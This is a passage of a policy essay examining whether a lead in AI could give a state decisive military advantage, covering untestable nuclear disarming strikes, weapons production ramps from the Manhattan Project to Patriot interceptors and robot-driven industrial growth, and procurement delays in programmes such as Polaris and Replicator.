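| Independently | 54% | usually one survives |
| Partly together: a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that lowers the odds for each submarine from 99% to 59% | 80% | about five survive if the flaw is there, usually one if it is not |
| Entirely together | 95% | all 12 survive |

Correlation makes complete success more likely but also makes the worst failures much worse. If failures are independent, the attacker can get a fair idea of its chances by practising on one submarine at a time. If they are correlated, most of the danger comes from a hidden flaw that practice may never reveal, because the rival has good reason to save its best countermeasure for a war. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could deliberately mislead the attacker in its own missile tests, to corrupt the data used to train the attacker's AI.

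Cyberattacks are also hard to test. An attacker that tested its software on a rival's nuclear network might appear to be starting a war. It would have to use a copy instead, built only from what it knew about the network, which is one of the rival's best-protected secrets.

### What the attacker can test

The attacker could still test parts of such a strike separately. It could fire its missiles on a range, try its interceptors against its own decoys, test its sensors against its own submarines, and count how often it lost track of the rival's submarines in peacetime. Years of good results would justify far more confidence than a computer model alone. They would also rule out many of the ordinary faults that have delayed American hypersonic missiles.

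The Cold War suggests a state can get fairly far this way. In his longer study, Pimpale says that by the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and that a secret American study in 1983 found, on generous assumptions, that a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people usually acknowledge, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike. The United States did not attack, so nobody learned whether its good peacetime results would have carried over to a war.

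Testing each part separately also doesn't show how the parts could interfere with one another. The explosions might make the sensors lose contact, or a delay in one part of the attack might give the rival time to fire from elsewhere. An AI system could predict many of these problems, and a cautious attacker would add spare weapons to compensate. But Fearon's point still holds for any problem that appears only when the whole attack happens at once against an enemy who is fighting back.

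### Whether better computers could settle the matter

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than Fearon. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that more sensors and better computers will not reliably give an attacker a complete picture. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, explains his two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because of faulty equipment or deliberate deception. To decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the rival is deceiving it, and it cannot get that theory from the data because they may be part of the deception.

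The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the computing a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Suppose satellites detect 50 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a million billion, and each extra object doubles the number. More data rule out some combinations but also add to the work of fitting all the data together. Geist argues that this work can grow too fast for any computer to keep up, and the answer is only useful if it arrives before the launchers move.

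Lin admires the book but sees two limits to this argument. The mathematical result applies to the worst case, and real battlefield problems may be easier. An attacker can also look for a nearly right answer, which often takes far less computing. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist either.

These limits matter less for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle. An army that finds nine out of ten enemy tanks will probably do very well, but an attacker that finds nine out of ten missile submarines may lose many of its cities. A rival trying to hide its forces will also try to create the worst case. Geist expects AI to help it do so, and a Modern War Institute article on superintelligence and deterrence gives examples such as faked satellite images and underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The argument from unreliable data is therefore stronger than the argument from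 complexity, because a faster computer or a clever shortcut could weaken only the latter.

### Attacking or threatening without certainty

Leaders often act without being certain, so they might launch a disarming strike even though they can't test it. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how much such a strike would have to destroy. Most academic specialists think it would have to destroy almost every weapon to be worth considering, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities would be far less bad than losing twenty.

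The number of warheads that would get through depends on both the strike and the missile defence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Suppose a strike destroys 95 per cent of them and China fires the remaining 30. If the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, three get through on average, and the chance that none does is only 4 per cent. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through rises to 74 per cent. Excellent defences could therefore make up for an imperfect strike, as Pimpale argues, but the attacker would have to trust two untested systems instead of one.

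Whether the destruction of three cities would be acceptable is a political question. A government that expected to lose everything if it waited might accept it. But in the only comparable case, the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would act even if an AI system gave a location for every Chinese nuclear weapon. That seems right for a new system, but a government that had relied on the same AI for years and rarely found it wrong might trust it too much.

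The leading state might not have to attack. Pimpale's longer study considers a state that openly builds its satellites and interceptors until the rival concludes that it could not retaliate, and gives in without a war. The lack of testing affects both sides in this case, because the rival has never tried its second-strike capability against the new defences either. The rival's government might be less confident than Fearon is that some of its weapons would get through.

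A threat of this kind would probably work better on minor issues than on vital ones. In Fearon's auction, a state fighting for its survival will bid very high, and the leader would have to risk its own cities on a plan it had never tried. The leader could instead make a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this approach but warns that nobody can easily predict which demand would be one too many.

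The open approach also gives the rival a reason to act early. In other chapters of the book that contains Fearon's, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both argue that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that feared it was about to lose its second-strike capability might attack first, even if the fear was mistaken. Launching tens of thousands of interceptors would take years, and everyone could watch. Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of satellite pictures the AI leader already collects would be much harder to notice. Such an improvement might give the rival no warning.

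### What the defender can do

The defender has some cheap ways to protect its launchers. Lalwani mentions hanging netting over roads and building decoy launchers, and Winter-Levy adds that real launchers could drive faster. None of these requires advanced AI. A state can also develop weapons that missile defences are not designed to stop. Fearon thinks worry about American missile defence helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a very long range.

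Testing is also easier for the defender than for the attacker. Lin points out that a state generally knows its own forces better than its enemies do, so it can simulate attacks on them and try out different countermeasures. It can hide a launcher, see whether its own satellites find it, and try something else the following week. It can't be sure that a more advanced enemy would be fooled too, but it only needs to keep the attacker in doubt, because a disarming strike requires near certainty.

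These advantages don't help a state that reacts too slowly. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, which helped the US Navy track them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The defender might also run out of money. If the leader's costs fall and the defender's do not, each new silo or submarine could cost the defender more than the leader spends on countering it. Pimpale expects the leader to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce new ones, though the outcome would not depend on engineering alone.

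Some nuclear powers are much more exposed than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so the essay expects it to decline economically rather than lose its weapons in a single attack. It considers smaller nuclear powers far more vulnerable because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. These are one writer's judgements, not results from a detailed model, but they fit the arithmetic above, since twelve targets are much easier to destroy than a hundred and a few surviving missiles are easier to intercept than sixty.

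A frightened defender could also protect its deterrent in more dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might give more people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Either would make a disarming strike harder, because killing the country's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation, but either would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

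## Building weapons in large numbers

Pimpale's plan for disarming a nuclear rival calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. American factories delivered 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. The two weapons are very different, but comparing the numbers gives some idea of how much a state might have to expand production before a good design gave it a decisive advantage. According to premise 4 of the bottleneck argument, manufacturers can't expand production quickly.

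### How a production ramp works

To make ten times as many missiles, a company needs more of the moulds, jigs and test rigs made for each part. Specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive. Engineers then have to install it and show that parts from the new line are as good as the old ones. Its suppliers have to do the same for their own parts, and several may need the same scarce materials. New workers are slower at first and spoil more parts.

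The part in shortest supply limits how many missiles a factory can build each year. If suppliers can make c of a part each year and every missile uses n of them, there are enough for c/n missiles. The factory's yearly output can't exceed the smallest value of c/n for any part.

Suppose suppliers can make enough rocket motors for 650 missiles a year and enough seekers, the sensors that guide a missile to its target, for 900. The final assembly line can handle 1,500. The factory will finish only 650 missiles a year. A bigger assembly line would not raise output, and doubling the supply of motors would raise it only to 900, because the seekers would then run short.

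Better AI should help with production. It could track thousands of suppliers at once, order scarce parts before they ran out, or redesign a missile around a part that is easier to get. But engineers would have to repeat some of the tests on a redesigned missile, and manufacturers would still have to build any extra motor plants they needed.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on making the explosive material. It enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to raise the share of the rare isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and made plutonium in reactors at Hanford, Washington. The official history, *The New World* (1962) by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, gives the project's spending up to the end of 1945.

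| Spending to the end of 1945 | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design, assembly and testing) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Heavy water plants and overheads | 64 | 3% |

If an AI had given the US government a perfect atomic bomb design in 1942 and made all other research unnecessary, the Manhattan Project would have cost about 8 per cent less.

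Spending is a poor guide to time, but the dates for the uranium bomb support the same conclusion. The bomb was ready by early May 1945 except for its uranium. Officials then expected to have enough for one bomb by August and for a second around December. Design did delay the plutonium bomb. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from a reactor was much more prone to spontaneous fission than their earlier samples, so Los Alamos had to replace its first design with a harder one. A superhuman designer would have found the new design sooner, but nobody could have measured the problem until a reactor had made some plutonium.

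The project also shows how fast a determined government can build. Work on the main plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford began in 1943, and the United States used both kinds of bomb in August 1945. The project built several kinds of uranium plant before anyone knew which would work best. When copper ran short, it borrowed over 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets for one of them. Two and a half years is very quick for a new industry, but at that pace a state with a two-year AI lead would lose the lead before it had its first bomb.

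### Patriot and THAAD interceptors

The Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE interceptor destroys an incoming missile by flying into it. In January 2026, its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), reported the 620 deliveries and agreed to raise its capacity to about 2,000 a year. Later that month, Lockheed Martin (2026) agreed to increase production of THAAD interceptors, which stop missiles at greater heights, from 96 a year to 400.

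In July the government awarded a seven-year Patriot contract worth up to $58.62 billion. Lockheed Martin (2026) said it would triple capacity by the end of 2030. The seven-year THAAD contract is worth up to $35 billion.

Going from 620 to 2,000 in five years means growing by about 26 per cent a year, or doubling roughly every three years. Patriot output had already risen by more than 60 per cent in the two years before the agreement, about the same pace. So the plan is to continue a rapid expansion rather than speed it up. It is still much more ambitious than the previous target of 750 a year by 2027, reported in Shephard's *Lockheed's deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. On a steady path to 2,000, Lockheed would make about 990 that year.

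The United States urgently needs more missile interceptors. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, cites an estimate that the war with Iran used up about two thirds of America's pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors. The Pentagon wants to buy nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors in the long term. Building them would take almost 20 years at the old production rates and just under six at the planned rates, not counting the years needed to reach those rates or any interceptors sold to allies.

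The Pentagon has begun to deal directly with component makers. In August 2026 it announced agreements to set up a second source of Patriot rocket motors and to expand production of the devices that prevent accidental ignition. For THAAD, the parts include mid-body shells and muzzle covers. These sound much easier to make than a seeker, but a shortage of them can also stop a production line. A month later L3Harris, which already makes rocket motors for the Patriot interceptor, won a $4.7 billion deal to help increase production of the interceptor (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Seeker production was already rising. In 2024 Boeing expected to beat its previous annual record for PAC-3 seekers by about 20 per cent (Judson, 2024, *Boeing on track to break PAC-3 Missile seeker annual production record*).

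These deals suggest which parts worry officials, but they don't prove which part currently limits the rate of production. Short contracts can limit production as well as engineering, because companies hesitate to build a plant for orders that may stop after a year. The Pentagon therefore also wants seven-year contracts with Lockheed's suppliers, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *Lockheed to triple production of interceptor missiles in Pentagon deal*. Ames (2026), in *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action*, says that the Army's long contract should give firms the confidence to hire skilled workers, secure raw materials and invest in factories. The Army had not committed any funds when it awarded the contract.

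Lockheed expects its workforce in Camden, Arkansas, where it assembles the Patriot interceptors, to grow by roughly 50 per cent, from 1,200 to about 1,850, while capacity triples. It is also spending $8 billion to $9 billion by 2030 to modernise more than 20 munitions plants. Replacing all the assembly workers with robots would therefore remove only one of the limits on production. To remove the others, robots would also have to build the plants and make the components.

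### AI directing human workers

Some researchers expect robots to do that. But Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, that output could jump even before capable robots exist. Workers could wear cameras and microphones while an AI watched what they did, told them how to do it better and coordinated the whole factory. They estimate a one-time gain of about tenfold.

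| Source of the gain | Estimated increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | the top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2x | office workers whom AI has replaced move into physical jobs |

Multiplying these gives twelve, which the note rounds to ten. But the gains probably overlap, since top firms may be more productive partly because they employ better workers. Those firms may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece would not supply.

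Electricity is another obstacle. American utilities already run at about 73 per cent of capacity, so without new power plants they could supply only about a third more power. Factories could then make ten times as much only if they used far less energy per item. Parts shortages could also limit production. Doubling the number of workers in a missile factory would not help much if it didn't have enough rocket motors.

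Getting more output from existing factories could be the most important part of the argument for a state with a short lead, because it needs no new robots. Many factories run only one shift a day, five days a week. If AI management and extra shifts tripled output of Patriot interceptors and all their components within a year, the United States would reach its 2030 target several years early.

### How quickly robots could double

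After that, Forethought expects growth to come from robots building more robots and the factories and machines they need. It makes two estimates of how long the total would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

One method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that turned out $1 billion of new factory equipment a year could, in principle, copy itself in a year. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so

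doubling time ≈ 5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip: the Patriot contract alone averages over $8 billion a year. The mistake makes no difference to the ratio.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Factories take time to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, both of which would lengthen the doubling time. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI control might make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Their adjusted estimate is about a year or less, though the reduction from two years, which came from measured data, is a judgement.

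The figures also cover all of manufacturing, including goods such as food and medicines that can't be used to build factories. The economy would therefore first have to make more machinery and less of other things. It would also need more mines and power stations, which manufacturing figures don't include.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was as good as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year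 or less. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

The paper's main text concludes that doubling would take "on the order of a year", while its appendix concludes that it would take "on the order of a few years". The difference hardly matters for a forecast of the distant future, but it could determine whether a state with a two-year lead gets two doublings or none.

The note also expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. It estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. By analogy with fruit flies and rats, it suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, but only after several slower doublings.

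### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could prepare for war.

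To see how such tables can give a growth rate, imagine an economy with one product, a machine that makes more machines. Let a be the share of its output that it uses up as materials and energy, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k the amount of equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output. If it reinvests everything left over, it grows at a rate of

g = (1 − a − d)/k

Suppose an economy uses up 50 per cent of its output, uses another 10 per cent to replace equipment, and needs 0.7 units of equipment for each unit of yearly output. The remaining 40 per cent goes into new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 a year. If the economy reinvests continuously, it doubles in ln(2)/g years, or about 1.2 years.

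A real economy needs one such balance for every industry. Steel production, for example, has to cover everything that uses steel, including repairs and new factories. A computer then looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow together fastest. That mix has much more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods.

Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, finds a growth rate of 0.56 a year with current operating hours and an allowance for the cost of robots and computers. Running factories for longer hours raises the rate to 0.79, enough to double output in under 11 months. Adding construction delays and more expensive mining brings it down to 0.59, or a doubling every 14 months. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months if people consumed half of it and reinvested the rest.

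At $30,000, a robot that replaced one worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even robots that cost ten times as much would not slow growth much, because most of the equipment that the economy has to copy is buildings, machinery and power plants.

Binder's figures assume that machines can do every job. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed theories of growth under AI, agree that fully automating production would sharply raise the growth rate. But a few jobs that machines can't do could hold back the rest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a very preliminary paper, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these jobs "weak links" and argue that they would restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of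 workers limited it.

That answer works well when the missing input is labour, since people can change jobs, but less well when it is a specialised machine. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggests that the most advanced computer chips might be such a bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts it, since chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs. But he says he has not investigated in detail, and that the problem may not be visible in the tables because chips are counted within a larger industry.

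The table could also obscure a shortage of rocket motors, because it records an industry's total output as a sum of money and doesn't show whether one of its products is unavailable. The equipment data are even coarser, covering only about 70 industry groups. Binder's method is well suited to estimating how fast a whole economy could grow, but much less suited to predicting when a particular missile line would reach full production.

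His estimate is cautious in other ways, though, because it assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he looks at what an automated economy could gain by leaving out everything that exists only for human workers, or by bringing average plants up to the standard of the best.

### What limits robot production now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, starts from existing factories and components. It estimates that production of robots of all kinds has been doubling about every three years on average, while production of industrial arms, the most established kind, doubles about every eight years. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but makers produced only about 16,000 in 2025, many for research or publicity, so the trend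 may not last.

If demand suddenly became enormous, factory space would be the first limit. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for an urgent project in China. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months. If the leader in AI were a Western country and its rival were China, the rival might finish each new factory more than a year sooner.

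After factories, the tightest limit on making humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A typical humanoid uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either supply limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. The supply of cameras and batteries would allow far more.

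Half a million is about 30 times current production, so this limit would not apply immediately. The limit would also rise, because gears are much easier to make than advanced chips. Denain and Rivière think that after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

The study assumes that people run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It therefore does not refute Binder or Forethought, who ask what happens once robots can do the building. But an industrial explosion has to begin with robots from ordinary factories, and the study gives a better idea of how long that first stage might take.

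### The slow start and a short lead

Binder himself expects a slow start, because today's economy makes plenty of clothes and haircuts but relatively few machine tools, and it can't switch at once to the mix of output that would let it grow fastest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he models this shift industry by industry, on the condition that people's consumption doesn't fall. He uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the economy's size.

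| Assumptions (all from Binder's model) | Energy output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs for its present hours, no construction delay | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Equipment runs day and night, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Day and night, half-year delay, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | not given |

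The timeline starts when machines can already do every job, so it doesn't include any time needed to develop the robots or persuade investors to pay for them.

The steady growth rate matters for Binder's claim that a two-year head start means "four times the production". If two economies start at the same size and double every T years, and one starts L years earlier, the leader's output will be larger by a factor of

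2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times the output | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The slow start delays this advantage. In every scenario in Binder's model, the leader's energy output has yet to double after two years. In the scenario with present working hours, the leader reaches four times its original size after 6.2 years. A rival that started at the same size two years later would by then have about doubled, so the leader would be about twice as large as the rival. If the rival had started with twice as much industry, the two would be about equal.

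A state that expected to lead in AI for only two years should therefore care much more about the slow start than about the steady rate. The steady rate would matter later, if the rival was still behind.

An economy that doubled by copying its existing factories, as in Binder's model, would have twice as many tanks, but they would be no more advanced. The leader's AI would have to supply better designs separately, and those would need testing. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the idea that having double a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at the ordinary rate of a little over 2 per cent a year does take about 30 years to double, but most of that growth comes with better technology, which copying factories would not provide.

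### Making weapons without waiting for the economy to grow

A government can double its weapons without doubling its whole economy. If it spends 3 per cent of output on its forces, raising that to 15 per cent would give them five times the resources without any economic growth. In Binder's model, machinery and metals, which weapons makers need most, could also double within months.

Past wars suggest that this kind of diversion can be very fast. The wartime growth rates in this table come from Denain and Rivière, and the doubling times are calculated from those rates.

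| Product | Growth in yearly output | Doubling time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times a year | 6 months | historical |
| American fighters, Second World War | 2.8 times a year | 8 months | historical |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9 times a year | 13 months | historical |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times a year | 16 months | historical |
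| Patriot PAC-3 MSE, 2025 to 2030 | 1.3 times a year | 3 years | company plan |
| Fully automated economy | about 2 times a year | about 1 year | model |

Even without robots, American tank and fighter production grew faster than Binder's automated economy would. This is a serious problem for premise 4. The Patriot plan looks slow by comparison, which suggests that a government willing to take over factories and pay any price could expand production much faster.

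If factories made 620 of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors in the first year and then doubled output every year, they would finish in the eighth year. If output grew at the pace of the Patriot plan, they would finish in the seventeenth. Finishing in five years, the upper end of Pimpale's estimate, would require output to more than triple every year. American tank production grew that fast, but fighter production did not. This is only an illustration, since orbital interceptors don't exist yet and production might start at a higher or lower rate.

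Making weapons early also slows industrial growth, because missiles, unlike machine tools, can't help make more machine tools. In Binder's model, a planner who looks far enough ahead should build up heavy industry first and switch to the final product only near the end, whatever that product is. A state with a secure ten-year lead could do this and end up with an enormous arsenal. With a two-year lead, it would still be building factories when its rival caught up, so it would do better to convert its existing factories to weapons production.

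### Whether ordinary factories can make missiles

Tank and fighter production grew so fast partly because the United States converted its car factories. A car plant already had presses, engine shops and workers who knew how to assemble heavy machines. Modern factories can also change products fairly quickly. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

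A leader in AI that wanted large numbers of weapons could design them around what its factories can already make. Ordinary machine shops could make many of a missile's metal parts, electronics firms could make the circuit boards, and printed airframes like Venom's need no special tooling. Cheap drones are even easier to make this way, as the small workshops that supply Ukraine have shown.

Solid rocket motors are much harder to make. A mistake while mixing or casting the propellant can blow up the building, so motor plants spread this work over separate, well-protected buildings. Robots could keep people away from the danger, but an explosion would still destroy the plant. The Pentagon is arranging seven years of orders to get a second supplier of Patriot motors, which suggests that a car factory could not be converted to make them in a few months.

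Building a new industry can also take years, even in wartime. The United States increased its output of synthetic rubber more than fourfold each year during the Second World War, but needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are even harder to produce.

General-purpose robots could help by building the specialised plants. If they could put up a rocket-motor factory as fast as Tesla built its Shanghai plant, the leader might have the building and machinery within a year. It would then have to fire sample motors to check that the factory's output was safe and consistent, and the interceptors would still need seekers. A leader could probably use better AI to make drones and shells in large numbers within a year or two. Orbital interceptors and submarine-hunting sensors, which matter far more against a nuclear power, would probably take longer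 because the leader would have to create much of the industry that makes them.

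## Procurement and military adoption

A state could have a tested design and a factory ready to make it, and still wait years for someone to approve the purchase. Premise 5 of the bottleneck argument is that institutions add delay that AI does not remove. But people made the rules behind this delay and can change them, unlike the curing time of rocket propellant. If rules, budgets and habits cause most of the delay, a frightened government might get rid of it in months.

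### Where American programmes wait

An American armed service has to settle what a weapon must do, find money for it, choose a contractor, win approval for its test plan and decide to produce the weapon in quantity. The last column of the table gives remedies that the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* proposed in November 2025. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

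| Step | Common reasons for waiting | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | many offices have to agree; long studies compare the alternatives | replace the studies with experiments and demonstrations |
| Budget | planning starts about two years ahead; Congress often votes late | let programme leaders move money without asking Congress |
| Contract | long negotiations; losing bidders protest | cut the rules, settle protests faster and make losers pay |
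| Test approval | reviews of the plan; too few ranges and test missiles | more equipment and testers, fewer overseers |
| Production decision | unfinished tests; orders that change every year | larger and longer contracts |

The sponsors of the SPEED Act, a 2025 bill in the House of Representatives, said approving a requirement took nearly 800 days. If a service waited for approval before planning a budget, more than four years would pass before it could sign a contract, with nothing yet tested or built. In practice the steps overlap, and urgent programmes can skip some of them. GAO's 11-year average leaves out much of this waiting because it comes before a programme's official start.

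Better AI could help with the paperwork by drafting a requirement, comparing the alternatives and checking a contract in an afternoon. But officials would still have to agree, and a better document wouldn't settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force over funding.

In *Competing in Time* (2021), written for the Hudson Institute, William Greenwalt and Dan Patt argue that American development cycles have lengthened since the 1950s. They put much of the blame on a planning and budgeting system introduced in the early 1960s, which makes officials define programmes years before they can know what they need. The timing fits, but weapons became far more complicated over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the budget system caused.

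Budgeting practices can also cause physical shortages. The Department of War admits that officials have often cut munitions orders to cover shortfalls in other programmes, so the quantities vary widely from year to year. Companies decided against building factories because orders were so uncertain, and those factories would still be missing if the practice ended today.

### The Mustang and Polaris

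Britain ordered the P-51 Mustang from North American Aviation in late May 1940, and the prototype flew about five months later, in late October. Britain bought the plane directly from the company, so the order did not have to go through the US Army's process for choosing fighters.

The Mustang took five months to design and prototype, but much longer to affect the war. The Royal Air Force first used it in combat in May 1942. The version with the better engine, which Lavelle describes, began escorting American bombers over Europe in December 1943, three and a half years after the British order. Cutting the five months to a week would have made little difference to that date unless the designers had also chosen the right engine at the start.

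Polaris, the first American missile that a submarine could fire from underwater, was a much harder project. Engineers needed a large solid-fuel rocket, a guidance system that worked from a moving boat, and an unusually small nuclear warhead. The Pentagon approved the programme in December 1956. A submarine fired the missile from underwater in July 1960, and the first armed patrol began that November.

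The US Navy's Polaris team fielded a new kind of missile in four years without modern computers. Major American programmes now take about three times as long, and complexity alone can't explain the difference. The Navy gave one office control of almost the whole project, and the government gave it top priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Navy also accepted a shorter range than it wanted in the first version, and had a shipyard cut a half-built attack submarine in two to insert a section for the missiles.

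The haste led to unreliable warheads. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded as intended. A few years later, technicians found that a safety device in the warheads could jam as it aged, and by some estimates more than half of the warheads of one version would have failed. The successful test had not revealed this fault, so for some years the United States relied on a weaker deterrent than it thought.

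Polaris and the Mustang are also famous because they worked, so they show what is possible under pressure but not how hurried programmes usually turn out. General Motors tried to build another fighter, the P-75, quickly from parts of existing aircraft. The US Army ordered 2,500 of them but cancelled the programme in 1944 with only a handful built.

### Ukraine's drones and the Replicator programme

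Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made about two million in 2024 and planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025. Soldiers and manufacturers often speak of changing a drone's radio or software every few weeks or months because the Russians learn to jam it. These intervals are impressions from the front, not measured averages, but they are much shorter than the wait for a requirement that takes 800 days to approve.

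The buying process is short too. Frontline units can order drones through a government online market, partly using points they earn for confirmed hits. Makers quickly lose customers if their drones stop working.

But Ukraine has achieved this speed with small machines that use many commercial parts. It tests them in combat, and its soldiers will accept a drone that often fails, because the alternative may be no drone. Fast procurement has not given Ukraine a decisive advantage, since Russia also adapts quickly.

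The United States tried to buy cheap drones quickly through a programme called Replicator. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received only hundreds, according to press reports. Ukraine made an average of more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024, roughly Replicator's whole target. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of Replicator's drones were larger and flew much farther, and others were uncrewed boats.

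Replicator had strong support from the Pentagon's leaders and avoided much of the usual process, so paperwork alone can't explain its problems. Press reports also mentioned unreliable systems, high prices and slow manufacturing. The Army has had similar trouble with SkyFoundry, its plan to make thousands of cheap drones a month in its own depots. Rich Martin, an Army supply official, says in Defense Daily's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* that neither the Army nor the country can yet make drones in the numbers needed. The Army now describes the plan as a partnership with commercial firms.

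A new artillery shell factory in Mesquite, Texas, has had even more basic difficulties. Defense Daily's *Army’s Mesquite Facility Not Close To Making 155mm Metal Parts* reports that nearly two years after the plant opened, the Army was still not close to producing metal parts there and was renegotiating the project with the contractor. Artillery shells are a very old technology, and since the plant already had a building and a contractor, waiting for approval was probably not its main problem.

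Since Replicator, the Pentagon has set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and in October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, officials were setting deadlines for working out the command's details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The Pentagon's reforms of 2025 and 2026

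Hegseth announced a broad reform of procurement on 7 November 2025. He renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing", according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025) by the law firm Covington. A separate Department of War memorandum covers how the services agree on joint requirements.

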